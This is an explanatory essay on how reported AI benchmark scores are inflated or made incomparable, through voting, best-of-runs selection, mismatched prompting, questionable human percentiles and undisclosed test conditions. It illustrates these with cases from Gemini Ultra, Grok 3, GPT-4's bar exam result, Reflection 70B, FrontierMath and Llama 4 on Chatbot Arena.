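A model with a 30% chance of solving each question has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. Its score on the same test can therefore be reported as 30% or 83%, depending on how many attempts are allowed. The higher figure assumes that every question is equally hard. A model that always solves three questions in ten and never solves the other seven scores 30% with either one attempt or five. Real tests fall between these two cases, so readers cannot calculate pass@5 from a single-attempt score, or the reverse.

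Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds is reasonable when the correct attempt can be identified without the answer key. For example, a mathematician can use a proof checker to discard 63 failed proofs and keep the one that works.

Taking a vote among a model's repeated attempts doesn't require the answer key, but it favours the model's most common answer, whether or not that is correct. Suppose a model chooses the right option 60% of the time and otherwise always chooses the same wrong one. A vote among five attempts is right 68% of the time, and a vote among 64 is right about 95% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 32% and 5%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting made small models worse on most of the hard science questions tested.

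The estimated accuracy of a vote also depends on how the answers are drawn. For one of those questions, the researchers had 71 answers and estimated how often a vote of 64 would be right. The estimate was 99.3% when they drew 64 answers without repeats, because each draw contained nearly all the same answers, and 70.5% when they allowed repeats.

### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

In December 2023, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *Introducing Gemini* that Google's Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts on it. On its product page, Google listed this score beside GPT-4's 86.4% and stated in a footnote that evaluations of earlier models used different prompting techniques.

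GPT-4 scored 86.4% with a prompt containing five solved examples. For Gemini, Google collected 32 attempts with written reasoning and took the most common answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise, it used the model's single most probable answer, without reasoning. Google chose how much agreement to require using separate validation questions. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives results for both models under both methods.

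| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 attempts with reasoning | 90.0% | 87.3% |
| Figures in the headline comparison | 90.0% | 86.4% |

GPT-4 scores 2.7 points higher than Gemini under the usual method, and Gemini scores higher by about the same amount under the new one. The headline gap of 3.6 points comes from comparing Gemini's higher score with GPT-4's lower one. The claim about human experts also depends on the method, since Gemini's 83.7% under the usual method is six points below the 89.8% that Google gave for experts.

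The new method raised Gemini's score by 6.3 points and GPT-4's by 0.9. Gemini may have had more to gain from reasoning, or Google may have designed the procedure around its own model. Pichai and Hassabis defended the method by saying that it lets the model think more carefully instead of relying on its first impression. That is a fair reason to report 90%, but it doesn't justify comparing that score with GPT-4's 86.4%, which was measured without the new method.

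The report mixed methods on GSM8K as well as MMLU. It gives Gemini Ultra 94.4% from a vote among 32 answers, and GPT-4 92.0% after extra training and with five examples in the prompt. The text nevertheless describes the previous best result of 92% as using the same technique. Google did include an unfavourable result in the same table, which shows GPT-4 ahead by more than seven points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

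Outsiders had trouble checking such figures. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) notes that Google reported a five-example score of 71.8% for the smaller Gemini Pro, while independent researchers got 65.2%. It complains that many developers don't publish enough about their prompts for anyone to recreate them.

### The Grok 3 chart

A similar dispute followed the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports a score of 93.3% on that year's 30-question AIME, labelled "cons@64", meaning a majority vote over 64 attempts. Data Phoenix's *the recently launched grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports that an OpenAI employee objected that xAI had compared this majority-vote score with a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high.

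| Model | One attempt | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not given |

On single attempts, Grok 3 falls from nearly seven points ahead of OpenAI's model to nine behind. A nine-point gap on 30 questions could be luck, so it isn't firm evidence that OpenAI's model was better either. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had copied OpenAI's practice. Data Phoenix disagrees because OpenAI had put the model it was promoting at a disadvantage, showing that it beat the older o1 with a single attempt even when o1 used a vote.

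xAI was also selective in its choice of tests. Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* points out that the company showed four evaluations, while comparable models launched with 10 to 20. Interconnects also asks what the shaded parts of the bars meant and how much computation each result took. It still considers Grok 3 one of the best models then available, so the dispute was more about the chart than the model.

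### The best of ten runs

A tester can inflate a score simply by running the same test several times and publishing the best result. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly, the standard error of its score on one run is √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points. The highest of ten values from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten runs should score about 64%, 14 points above the model's true 50%.

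| Runs tried | Expected excess of the best run, 30 questions | Expected excess, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 5 points | 1 point |
| 5 | 11 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 14 points | 3 points |
| 50 | 21 points | 5 points |

The calculation is a worst case for a model at this level, because real exams contain some questions that the model always solves and some that it never solves. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ten times on the 2024 AIME. It averaged 52.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points between runs. With that much variation, the best of ten runs would typically overstate the model's average score by about 10 points.

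A tester can inflate a score unintentionally by trying ten prompts, temperatures or saved versions of a model and keeping the best result. Privately testing many variants has a similar effect. In the electrical engineering benchmark, the format that worked best for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first 50 cases had a much larger average error on 100 new ones, where a different format did best. Retesting the chosen setup on new questions removes this bias, much as Jones and Bergen's new games did for their chosen persona prompt.

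### Gains that vanished on a retest

Hochlehnert and colleagues investigated how much of the reported progress in small mathematical reasoning models came from luck and settings. Changing only the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, moved scores on the 2024 AIME by up to 15 points. Changing only the temperature could move the average score by about as much. When they ran identical tests on five computer clusters, one model's average varied by 8 points and another's by 6, though luck alone would produce a gap of four or five points between the highest and lowest averages.

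They then retested published models under one procedure, running each model ten times on each AIME. Most models in the next table are versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that various teams had trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's original | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
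| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 24.0% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but in the retest, none of their three models scored significantly differently from the original model. DeepScaleR did gain about 8 points on both exams.

The models in between are harder to judge. Hochlehnert and colleagues say that the improvements fall within the range of the original model's runs, and they find no significant gain for STILL-3. That range is the right comparison for a single published run, but an average of ten runs varies much less. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is a little over 2 points, so STILL-3's 6-point gain on the 2024 exam is probably real for those 30 questions. Its gain on the 2025 exam is under 2 points.

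Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such fading gains as overfitting to the older exam, but the numbers for these models are only weak evidence of that. The original model also scored 6.4 points lower on the 2025 exam, and the additional drops for STILL-3 and FastCuRL are only about one standard error.

Other gains remained large in the retest. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on worked solutions from a larger model, scored 30.5% and 26.0% on the two exams, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from. The retest therefore shows that many of the published comparisons were too noisy to establish which methods worked, not that training small models to reason fails.

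### When a better prompt is fairer

Phi-4's score of 0.7% in the JSON test provides almost no information about what the model knew. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models lost marks when testers cut off their answers too early or left out the chat template, the standard format in which the models had learned to receive questions. A score that rises because testers corrected these mistakes is not inflated.

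How much help is fair depends on the claim. One successful prompt is enough to show that a model can solve a kind of problem, provided the prompt doesn't give away the answers and also works on new questions. Someone who claims that a model can't solve it must first search seriously for a better prompt. Estimating how well the model answers questions that ordinary users type in a hurry requires a separate test, using prompts like the ones people really write.

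Comparing models is harder still. Sclar and colleagues found that a prompt format that suits one model often doesn't suit another, so giving every model the same prompt favours some models by accident. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the settings for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. This is fair only if each model gets the same amount of tuning, on questions that don't count towards the final score. A developer who spends months tuning its own model and an afternoon tuning a rival's will get a flattering comparison, even if both are tested under the same rules.

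### What a checkable score includes

The guide from the international network of government testing bodies already asks testers to record the prompt, settings and scoring code. To check a score, an outsider also needs to know the limit on answer length, how answers the software couldn't read were handled, the number of attempts per question and the rule for combining them. For small benchmarks, Hochlehnert and colleagues ask testers to do at least ten runs and report the average and standard deviation. Even with all these details, readers can't detect selective reporting unless the tester also states how many prompts, settings and runs they tried and how they chose among them.

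Some recent benchmarks address some of these problems. *Chartography* (2026), a test of reading professional charts, gives each model 20 attempts at each of 100 tasks and reports the average success rate, which was 45.0% for the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It warns readers not to rank one model above another when their confidence intervals overlap. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* publishes its prompt and the logs of individual runs, so readers can see whether a model got the mathematics wrong or the software misread its answer.

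*The Wording Effect* (2026) proposes reporting the worst and best accuracy across rewordings of the same questions alongside the usual score. This range would have shown that the rankings of 2023 were fragile. It tends to widen as testers add rewordings, so two models' ranges are comparable only if both models were tested on the same rewordings.

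## Comparing a model's exam score with human candidates

Few people know whether 298 points out of 400 on an American bar exam is a good result, so reports about models often convert such scores into percentiles. A percentile is the share of a reference group that scored lower. Whoever reports the percentile chooses the group, and the same score can be near the top of one group and below the middle of another.

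### How a score becomes a percentile

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use, has a multiple-choice half and a written half, each worth 200 points. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the 200 multiple-choice questions correctly, which a conversion chart turns into 157 or 158 points. If a group's total scores follow a bell curve, the percentile of a score x is

Φ((x − μ)/σ),

where μ is the group's average, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

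Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, estimated that first-time test-takers had an average score of 287.6, and his results imply a standard deviation of about 35. A score of 298 is 0.3 standard deviations above that average, at the 62nd percentile. In a group whose average was 20 points lower, the same score would be at the 81st percentile.

Small differences in score change a candidate's percentile most near the middle of the distribution, where many candidates have similar scores. Martínez found that GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right with a bare prompt and 79.5% with a prompt that included worked examples. Those 8.6 points moved it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates on that half of the exam.

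### The "top 10%" claim

LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023) reported that two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, conducted the simulated exam behind OpenAI's March 2023 "top 10%" claim with two colleagues from Casetext, a company whose new legal assistant used GPT-4. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) gives a total of 297 points: 157 for multiple choice, 84 for six essays and 56 for two practical tasks, such as drafting a legal memo. OpenAI reported 298, a negligible difference.

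The percentile was much less well documented than the score. Martínez found no source for it in OpenAI's report, which nevertheless described its percentiles as conservative. A draft of the Katz paper mentioned it only in a footnote, citing a chart "generally available online". The organization that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The best-known charts come from Illinois, which published them for a similar exam of its own before adopting the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2019. In the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

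The claim became broader as others repeated it. Martínez cites a Forbes headline claiming that GPT-4 beat 90% of "lawyers", although the people in the chart were exam candidates, many of whom had failed. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, Illinois Tech, went beyond exams, announcing proof that AI can perform complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans".

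### February candidates and July candidates

Most new law graduates take the bar exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February. The Bar Examiner's *First-Time Exam Takers and Repeaters in 2025* (2026) gives figures for Illinois.

| Illinois, 2025 | February | July |
|---|---|---|
| First-time candidates | 219 | 1,861 |
| Repeat candidates | 535 | 407 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 53% | 84% |
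| Repeat candidates who passed | 36% | 30% |

Repeat candidates made up 71% of the February group and 18% of the July group. They don't explain the whole difference in results, since first-time candidates also did much worse in February. (Some of these first-time candidates may have failed in another state, because Illinois counts only attempts made in Illinois.) In the older charts that Martínez used, the median candidate scored about 264 in February and 282 in July. Illinois now requires 266 to pass, so the February chart compared GPT-4 with a group whose median candidate would fail.

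Martínez worked out GPT-4's percentile in four groups. The first two rows below come from the Illinois charts, and the other two come from his estimates.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

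The paper's abstract puts GPT-4's score on the whole exam at the 48th percentile among those who passed, instead of the 45th, but the 45th fits the paper's other results. By its estimates, 62% of first-time candidates scored below GPT-4 and 31% scored below 270, the most common pass mark. Among first-time candidates who scored at least 270, the share below GPT-4 is therefore (62 − 31)/(100 − 31), or about 45%.

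Martínez's estimate that GPT-4's written work falls at the 15th percentile of successful candidates is probably too low. He removed everyone with fewer than 135 points on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. But a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays, so he removed some candidates who passed despite writing worse than GPT-4. If the correlation between the two halves were 0.7, the same bell curves would put GPT-4 at about the 20th percentile, which is still a poor result on the half of the exam that most resembles legal work.

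Which row to use depends on the claim. July candidates are the natural comparison for a claim about "test takers", since July is the main sitting, while a claim that a model outperforms new lawyers requires a comparison with the people who passed. Even then, a percentile shows only how people did, which may be well below what they could have done, because candidates gain little from exceeding the pass mark. *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024) quotes Martínez's comparison with a military fitness test, in which someone who needs a seven-minute mile may not train to run a faster one.

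### Could anyone confirm the 297?

Martínez confirmed GPT-4's score on the multiple-choice half of the exam. He ran the model on the official questions 50 times, with prompts modelled on the originals, and it averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the published figure.

GPT-4's score on the written half is less certain. Katz and a co-author, one a law professor and the other a practising attorney, agreed on marks out of six by comparing its answers with sample answers that state examiners publish as good. Nobody outside the examining bodies knows what marks those samples received, so matching one doesn't establish a score. Official graders train, work from a detailed marking guide, and first mark 30 practice essays to check that they apply the same standard. They also don't know whose essay they are reading, whereas Katz and his co-author knew they were marking a model. Other lawyers who saw selected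 answers gave equal or higher marks, but they apparently had no official guide either.

Katz and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the written questions in an easier form. They had noticed that its answers were more detailed when it received one part of a question at a time, so they split the questions up. Human candidates see all the parts together and have to divide their time among them.

Converting the marks into points adds uncertainty. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6, or 70%, and its 84 and 56 points are exactly 70% of the 120 and 80 available. Real examiners instead adjust written marks so that their average and spread match those of the multiple-choice scores. A 4.2 could therefore have been worth more or less than 140 points, depending on how well other candidates wrote.

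These problems would have to be severe to turn the pass into a fail. GPT-4 scored 157 points on multiple choice, so it needed only 116 from the written half to reach 273, the highest pass mark of any state using the exam. By the same proportional conversion, 116 points is an average mark of about 3.5 out of 6. The markers would have had to be too generous by an average of 0.7 per answer, more than half the gap between GPT-4's marks and the 3.0 and 2.8 they gave ChatGPT. A smaller error would still change the percentile a lot. If GPT-4 lost nine points on the written half, it would still pass comfortably, but its written score would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates.

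### The original authors' reply

According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th-percentile figure and called it conservative. They said they had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have set back students' learning.

Neither point justifies using February candidates, or seems large enough to close the gap. To reach the 90th percentile on the July chart, which is 320 points, GPT-4 would have needed average essay marks of about 4.9 instead of 4.2. The candidates do change from year to year. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026) quotes the examiners' announcement that the national multiple-choice average fell from 142.4 in July 2025 to 140.7 in July 2026. But a fall of that size would raise GPT-4's percentile on the multiple-choice half by only two or three points.

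Martínez accepts that GPT-4 passed, and his recalculation still shows an improvement over GPT-3.5. Among first-time candidates, GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd. GPT-4 scored in the "top 10%" only when compared with a group made up largely of people who had already failed the exam.

This dispute matters much less for later models, at least on multiple choice. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each missed between 13 and 23 of 200 bar exam questions, compared with about 49 for GPT-4. Descrybe was promoting its own legal product over these three models, so it had no incentive to overstate their scores. Future percentile claims will need new reference groups because a redesigned bar exam is replacing the old one. NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction*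 warns readers not to compare scores from the two exams.

### What an exam takes for granted

Suppose a person and a model both score 298 on the bar exam, with fair marking and no leaked questions. The person has usually spent seven years at university, including law school, where teachers tested many things that the exam leaves out. The exam is a final check on top of that training, and it can be short because skills tend to go together in people. Someone who can write a sound essay on contract law can almost certainly follow a client's story and notice when an important document is missing. Examiners don't need to test those abilities separately in people, but nobody can assume a model has them just because it can write the essay.

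*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. The AIME, an American school competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A teenager who solves those problems can be trusted to multiply larger numbers, given time. A language model might solve the same problems but fail with larger numbers, and the exam wouldn't reveal that.

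In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that professional exams are an invalid way to compare people with bots. They add that the bar exam in particular puts too much weight on subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and too little on practical skills. The closed-book rule widens the models' advantage, because human candidates must rely on memory while a model has absorbed a vast amount of legal text in training. Lawyers can look things up at work, so superior recall is worth less there than in the exam.

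In August 2024, Barros, Moore and Barros-King gave GPT-4 many of the original bar questions and a final exam from a first-year property law course for *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam*. It did fairly well on the bar questions and poorly on the final. They explain that the bar questions contain cues to the relevant area of law, while the law school essay described some events and asked what legal issues they raised.

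In one of the exam's stories, a landowner sells a plot and tries to use the deed to reserve a right of way across it for a neighbour who is not part of the sale. Most American states don't allow this. GPT-4 listed general points about rights of way but missed the rule. When Barros and colleagues named the rule in the question, GPT-4 explained it well but wrongly concluded that the neighbour's right was valid. This was one exam from one course, so it can't show how often GPT-4 missed such issues. But spotting them is basic legal work, since clients don't usually know which rule applies.

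### Building a fair human baseline

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 32.4% of the papers compared models with a human baseline, a measurement of how people do on the same test. Only 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should report how many people took part in the human baseline, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. If there is no baseline, developers should explain why and offer another point of reference. OpenAI provided almost none of this information with its "top 10%" claim. Readers could not tell that the people in the chart had taken a slightly different exam in February,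 or that most of them were repeat takers.

Using real candidates' results on the same questions avoids some of these problems. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* did this with three sittings of the German medical licensing exam. GPT-4 got 85% of the questions right, while students averaged 76%. GPT-4 beat the average student, but these figures don't give its percentile, which also depends on how much students' scores varied. The study reports a standard deviation of 18 points, but this seems to describe how much the questions varied in difficulty.

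Even with a perfect human baseline, an exam is the wrong task for testing claims about professional work. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather see studies of professionals doing their real jobs with AI. NAAIMES (2026), produced by government testing bodies, likewise lists "human uplift studies" as a separate kind of evaluation. These studies measure whether people do a task better with an AI system than with existing tools such as internet search.

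### Exam scores as predictors

Exam scores can still be evidence of other abilities. In preliminary tests by Barros and colleagues in August 2025, GPT-5 did markedly better than GPT-4 on both the essay and the multiple-choice questions, including some of the issue-spotting that GPT-4 had failed. The model with better exam results was also more useful to a lawyer. Similarly, in mathematics, models won olympiad gold medals in 2025 before producing research proofs in 2026.

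These examples compare older models with newer ones, and newer models are better at almost everything. Someone choosing between two current models needs to know whether the one with the higher exam score will also do better at the job. The medical urgency test in the previous section suggests it may not, since Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 swapped ranks when the exam questions became conversations.

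*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a way to investigate this across many models. If several tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity), and their scores should correlate less with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). In law, researchers could give the same group of current models a bar exam, a set of unprompted client problems and an unrelated test. A strong correlation between the first two would justify using the exam to estimate how well those models handle client problems, even if their skills don't go together as they do in people.

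## Undisclosed training data, model versions and test conditions

Martínez could confirm GPT-4's multiple-choice score on the bar exam because he had the official questions and could still run the model. Outsiders often lack what they need for such a check. Developers rarely publish their training data, so nobody else can search it for test questions. Sometimes a developer has seen a test that its rivals haven't. Developers may also test one version of a model and release another, or give the model more computing time per answer than customers get. In either case, a lower score on a retest doesn't show that the first score was wrong. Developers seldom report how many runs they discarded, so readers can't correct for the developer's choice of the best one.

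Even developers who describe their training data may list only broad categories. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that it pre-trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, academic papers, news and other text, and that it tried to remove common test material. Readers cannot tell from this description whether the training data included a particular exam question.

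### Reflection 70B

On September 5, 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the startup OthersideAI, announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open-source model. He said he had trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further so that it would notice and correct its own mistakes, and he published scores that beat GPT-4o's on several benchmarks. Anyone could download the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so testers could check the claim within days. According to The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024), the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Reflection did worse than the Llama model Shumer had started from.

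Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong and mixed the weights of several models, while the copy on his company's server worked better. He then gave a few testers private access to a model. Enigrand's *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"* reposted a statement by Artificial Analysis, which called this model's performance impressive, though below the announced level, and added that it could not verify what it had tested. Someone who uses a model over the internet sees only the text it returns, which a different model could have written. Users also found signs that Reflection's server sometimes passed requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When new weights appeared, they again did much worse than the private model.

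About a month after the launch, Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, released the weights, the data, the evaluation code and new scores. VentureBeat (2024) reports both the original and the new scores.

| Benchmark | Announced | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| HumanEval | 91.0% | 89.0% |
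| GPQA | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| MMLU | 89.9% | 90.9% |

Chaudhary said a bug in how the evaluation code handled responses from an outside service had inflated some scores, including those on MATH and GSM8K. The smaller changes may be due to chance, since HumanEval has only 164 problems and a two-point fall is about three of them.

If the October model was the same as the September one, most of the announced scores were not far off. Nobody outside the two companies can confirm this, because testing the October release can't establish which model was answering in September. Chaudhary denied that the server had ever used Claude. A sceptic on Reddit pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that would reproduce the suspicious outputs. Artificial Analysis had also asked why the developers would publish a different version from the one it had tested privately.

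### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved just over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). The problems were new and unpublished, which should have ruled out contamination.

It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 problems, which Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI was still finalising that set after the o3 announcement. The contract also barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's role without the company's permission. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement, and Epoch AI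 accepted that it should have been more open with them.

In a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI not to train on the FrontierMath problems. Without seeing the training data, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept the agreement. Even if it doesn't train on the problems, a company that has seen them could tune its model on similar material or choose settings that work well on them.

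On April 18, 2025, Epoch AI reported that the version of o3 OpenAI had released scored about 10% in Epoch's own evaluation. The 15-point gap is about four standard errors, too large to be explained by luck. That leaves three possible explanations, all of which may be partly right.

OpenAI changed o3 between the December preview and the release. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* notes that the December model was a prerelease version, and Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI as saying that the company had since made o3 cheaper to run and more useful in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation found the released o3 did significantly worse than the preview on a separate reasoning test, which supports this explanation.

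The amount of computing also differed. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said that o3 passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning it got a lot of computing time for each answer. Gülen (2025) adds that OpenAI's published results included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's 10%. So OpenAI had disclosed a result close to the one customers would get, but headlines reported the higher one.

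Finally, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The difference could explain much of the fall in o3's score, but probably not all of it. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180 and o3 solved only the same 45, it would still have scored 15.5%.

Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much each difference contributed, because that would require running the December model on both sets of problems with both amounts of computing power.

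### Did seeing the problems help?

The held-out problems allow a partial check on whether OpenAI's access affected scores, at least for later models. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the held-out problems with its results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Tiers 1–3 are the original problems, and Tier 4 is a harder set that Epoch AI added later.

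| Problems | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held them out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The Tiers 1–3 result is only weak reassurance because, with 53 held-out problems, it is compatible with anything from no advantage to one of 25 points. The Tier 4 result is more convincing because the model did better on the held-out problems, and OpenAI hadn't seen even the questions for those. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro. Five of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved were held out, when an even spread would have given about three.

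These figures make it unlikely that OpenAI's later scores depended on knowing the solutions. They can't settle what happened with o3 in 2024.

### FrontierMath scores in late 2026

The dispute over o3 was about whether it could solve 25% of the problems or 10%. Models now solve nearly all of the hardest ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the second version of the benchmark, which Epoch AI released in June 2026 after correcting 135 problems and removing another 12, together 42% of the original. Scores rose across the board after the correction, so faulty problems had been lowering the earlier scores.

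Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Its developer, Anthropic, never had OpenAI's access to the problems, so high scores don't require that access. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in the new Tier 4. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that Astra also has a record score on Epoch AI's own index of mathematical ability.

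### Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors type a request, get answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models by these votes. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, which put the model in second place. But the rated model was an "experimental chat version", as Meta's announcement called it, not the one that people could download. The experimental version gave long, chatty answers full of emojis.

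The site's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. They published more than 2,000 of that version's contests and added the released version to the ranking, where it placed around 32nd. This is an unusually clean retest because only the model differed, while the site, voters and scoring rule stayed the same.

Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, and a Meta executive separately denied that the company had trained on test questions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, recalls that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results. LeCun told the Financial Times in early 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single model had all the scores that Meta published. However, LeCun didn't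 run the Llama 4 team, and it isn't clear how much of this he saw himself.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argues that the Arena's own rules encouraged selective reporting. The site let some companies test unreleased versions of their models privately and publish only the score they liked. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4. Publishing the best of so many scores inflates the result even if all 27 versions are equally good.

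They also found that the large companies received far more of the site's data. By their estimate, OpenAI got 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together got 29.7%. The data show what visitors ask and which answers they prefer. When the researchers trained a model on Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark more than doubled. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they had an interest in the outcome as well as inside experience of how the site works.

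The Arena's operators replied that their policy on private testing was public, and that one company's decision to submit more versions than another did not make the ranking unfair. They also disputed some of the figures and said it made no sense to publish scores for models that nobody could use. That last point seems right, but the operators could publish the number of private versions without their scores. Private testing is much less of a problem if the company releases the version it picked and new votes decide its rating, but Meta did not release its experimental version.

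### Scores that moved after publication

Forlini found a more recent example by comparing archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI published the announcement on September 3, 2026, took it down, and reposted it later that afternoon with several different scores. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test changed from 4.2% to 2% and back. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. On the test's 41 problems, those scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. A later version of the page gives 87.8% again.

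OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most tests vary by a few points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate of what the available models can do. Not all the changes favoured OpenAI, since two of Anthropic's models gained between one and two points on a medical test.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that a company can rerun tests under different conditions until the scores look good. They also complained that the technical document for Astra doesn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. Without that number, readers can't judge whether the drop from 4.2% to 2% is due to chance. The standard error of a 4.2% rate is 2 percentage points with 100 questions, so the drop could easily be chance, but only 0.6 points with 1,000 questions, which would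 make chance unlikely.

The announcement discloses some of the test conditions. It states that scores are "the maximum at any effort", so OpenAI ran models at several levels of reasoning and reported the best score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. According to a footnote, this harness changes two settings to match real use more closely. Forlini reports that Astra scored 63% with the benchmark's standard harness, still far ahead of any other public model.

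Like Gemini Ultra's 90% on MMLU, the higher figure may be a fair measure of what the model can do without being fairly comparable to rivals' scores from standard tests.

### Models that change or disappear

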